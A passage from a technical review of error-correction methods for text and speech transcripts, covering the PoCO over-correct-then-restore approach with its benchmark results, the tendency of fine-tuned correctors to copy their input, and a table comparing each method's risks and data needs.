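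These methods teach a model to leave correct text alone only if the preferred versions do so. If the people or programs choosing between two corrections favour the smoother one, the extra weight on edits would teach the model to make more fluency edits.

### Over-correcting on purpose

Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, observe that small trained models tend to miss errors, while large prompted ones tend to change too much. Their method, PoCO, combines the two to offset these weaknesses. It first prompts GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can". A 770-million-parameter version of T5 then receives both the source text and GPT-3.5's version, and writes the final correction.

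The T5 model trains on two targets for each sentence. One is the annotator's correction. The other, the recovered target, keeps only those of GPT-3.5's edits that match the annotator's and restores the source everywhere else. Here is how that would look if a recogniser had also misheard "March":

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | um we was told the clinic shot in Marsh |
| GPT-3.5's version | we were informed the clinic shut in Marsh |
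| Recovered target | um we was told the clinic shut in Marsh |
| Annotator's correction | um we was told the clinic shut in March |

T5 learns to undo needless changes by training on the recovered target. It also learns from the annotator's correction to fix errors that GPT-3.5 missed, which an edit gate or majority voting cannot fix.

On the BEA-2019 test essays, PoCO's second step raised precision from 51.9% to 78.0% and lowered recall only from 69.4% to 67.8%. For every 1,000 needed edits, this reduced unmatched edits from about 640 to 190 and correct edits by only 16. This is a much better trade-off than GECToR's bias or a strict prompt achieved, though those figures come from other essays or models. The final F0.5 was 75.7. PoCO was less successful on CoNLL-2014, where recall fell from 57.9% to 51.9% and the F0.5 of 65.1 was below that of several older systems.

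Encouraging over-correction in the prompt made only a modest difference. On the development essays, it raised GPT-3.5's recall from 51.7% to 54.8% and lowered its precision from 52.8% to 48.2%. Most of the improvement came from training T5 to clean up GPT-3.5's output. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4-Turbo with a detailed prompt instead of T5, recall rose but precision fell, and the overall result was worse. Both models are old, so a current one might do better.

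### How each method fails

A model can avoid all over-correction by copying its input, so a low break-rate alone doesn't show that training has worked. Fine-tuned models are particularly prone to copying, which Kaneko and Okazaki attribute to training data in which the input and output are nearly identical. The trained Gemma model returned 71.5% of 200 Sinhala literary drafts unchanged, although all of them needed editing, and only 4.0% of its outputs matched the human editor's version. Qwen3-8B did much the same after training on Frisian.

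| Method | Main risk | What it needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans or phrases | Edits in the wrong place, or none that match | Pairs of faulty and correct texts | Audiobooks, essays |
| Word labels | The right word is not on the list | Many corrected sentences | Essays |
| Recogniser's candidates | No candidate has the right word | An N-best list, and scores for the stronger version | Audiobooks, talks, read sentences |
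| Draft penalty | The model ends up copying the draft | Token probabilities and some reference texts | Translations |
| Added correct examples | Slightly too much training makes it miss errors | About 63,000 sentence pairs | Essays |
| Edit-wise preferences | The preferred versions may contain fluency edits | Pairs of better and worse corrections | Essays |
| PoCO | Needless edits that the second model fails to undo | Two models and corrected sentences | Essays |

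Only the edit formats and candidate lists were tested on speech, and all of that speech was read aloud or carefully prepared. The model used with the edit formats had also been trained on the same kind of audiobook it was tested on. The T5 results on TED talks are therefore the most useful evidence about new kinds of speech, because they show that a trained corrector made transcripts worse outside its domain and that a constraint prevented this.

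Models trained for restraint on essays would be risky to use on transcripts without further training, because the standard they learned would probably lead them to correct a speaker's dialect, as with the essay prompts. Replacing only the words marked as wrong would also be risky, because Qwen3-8B did this badly on scanned text.
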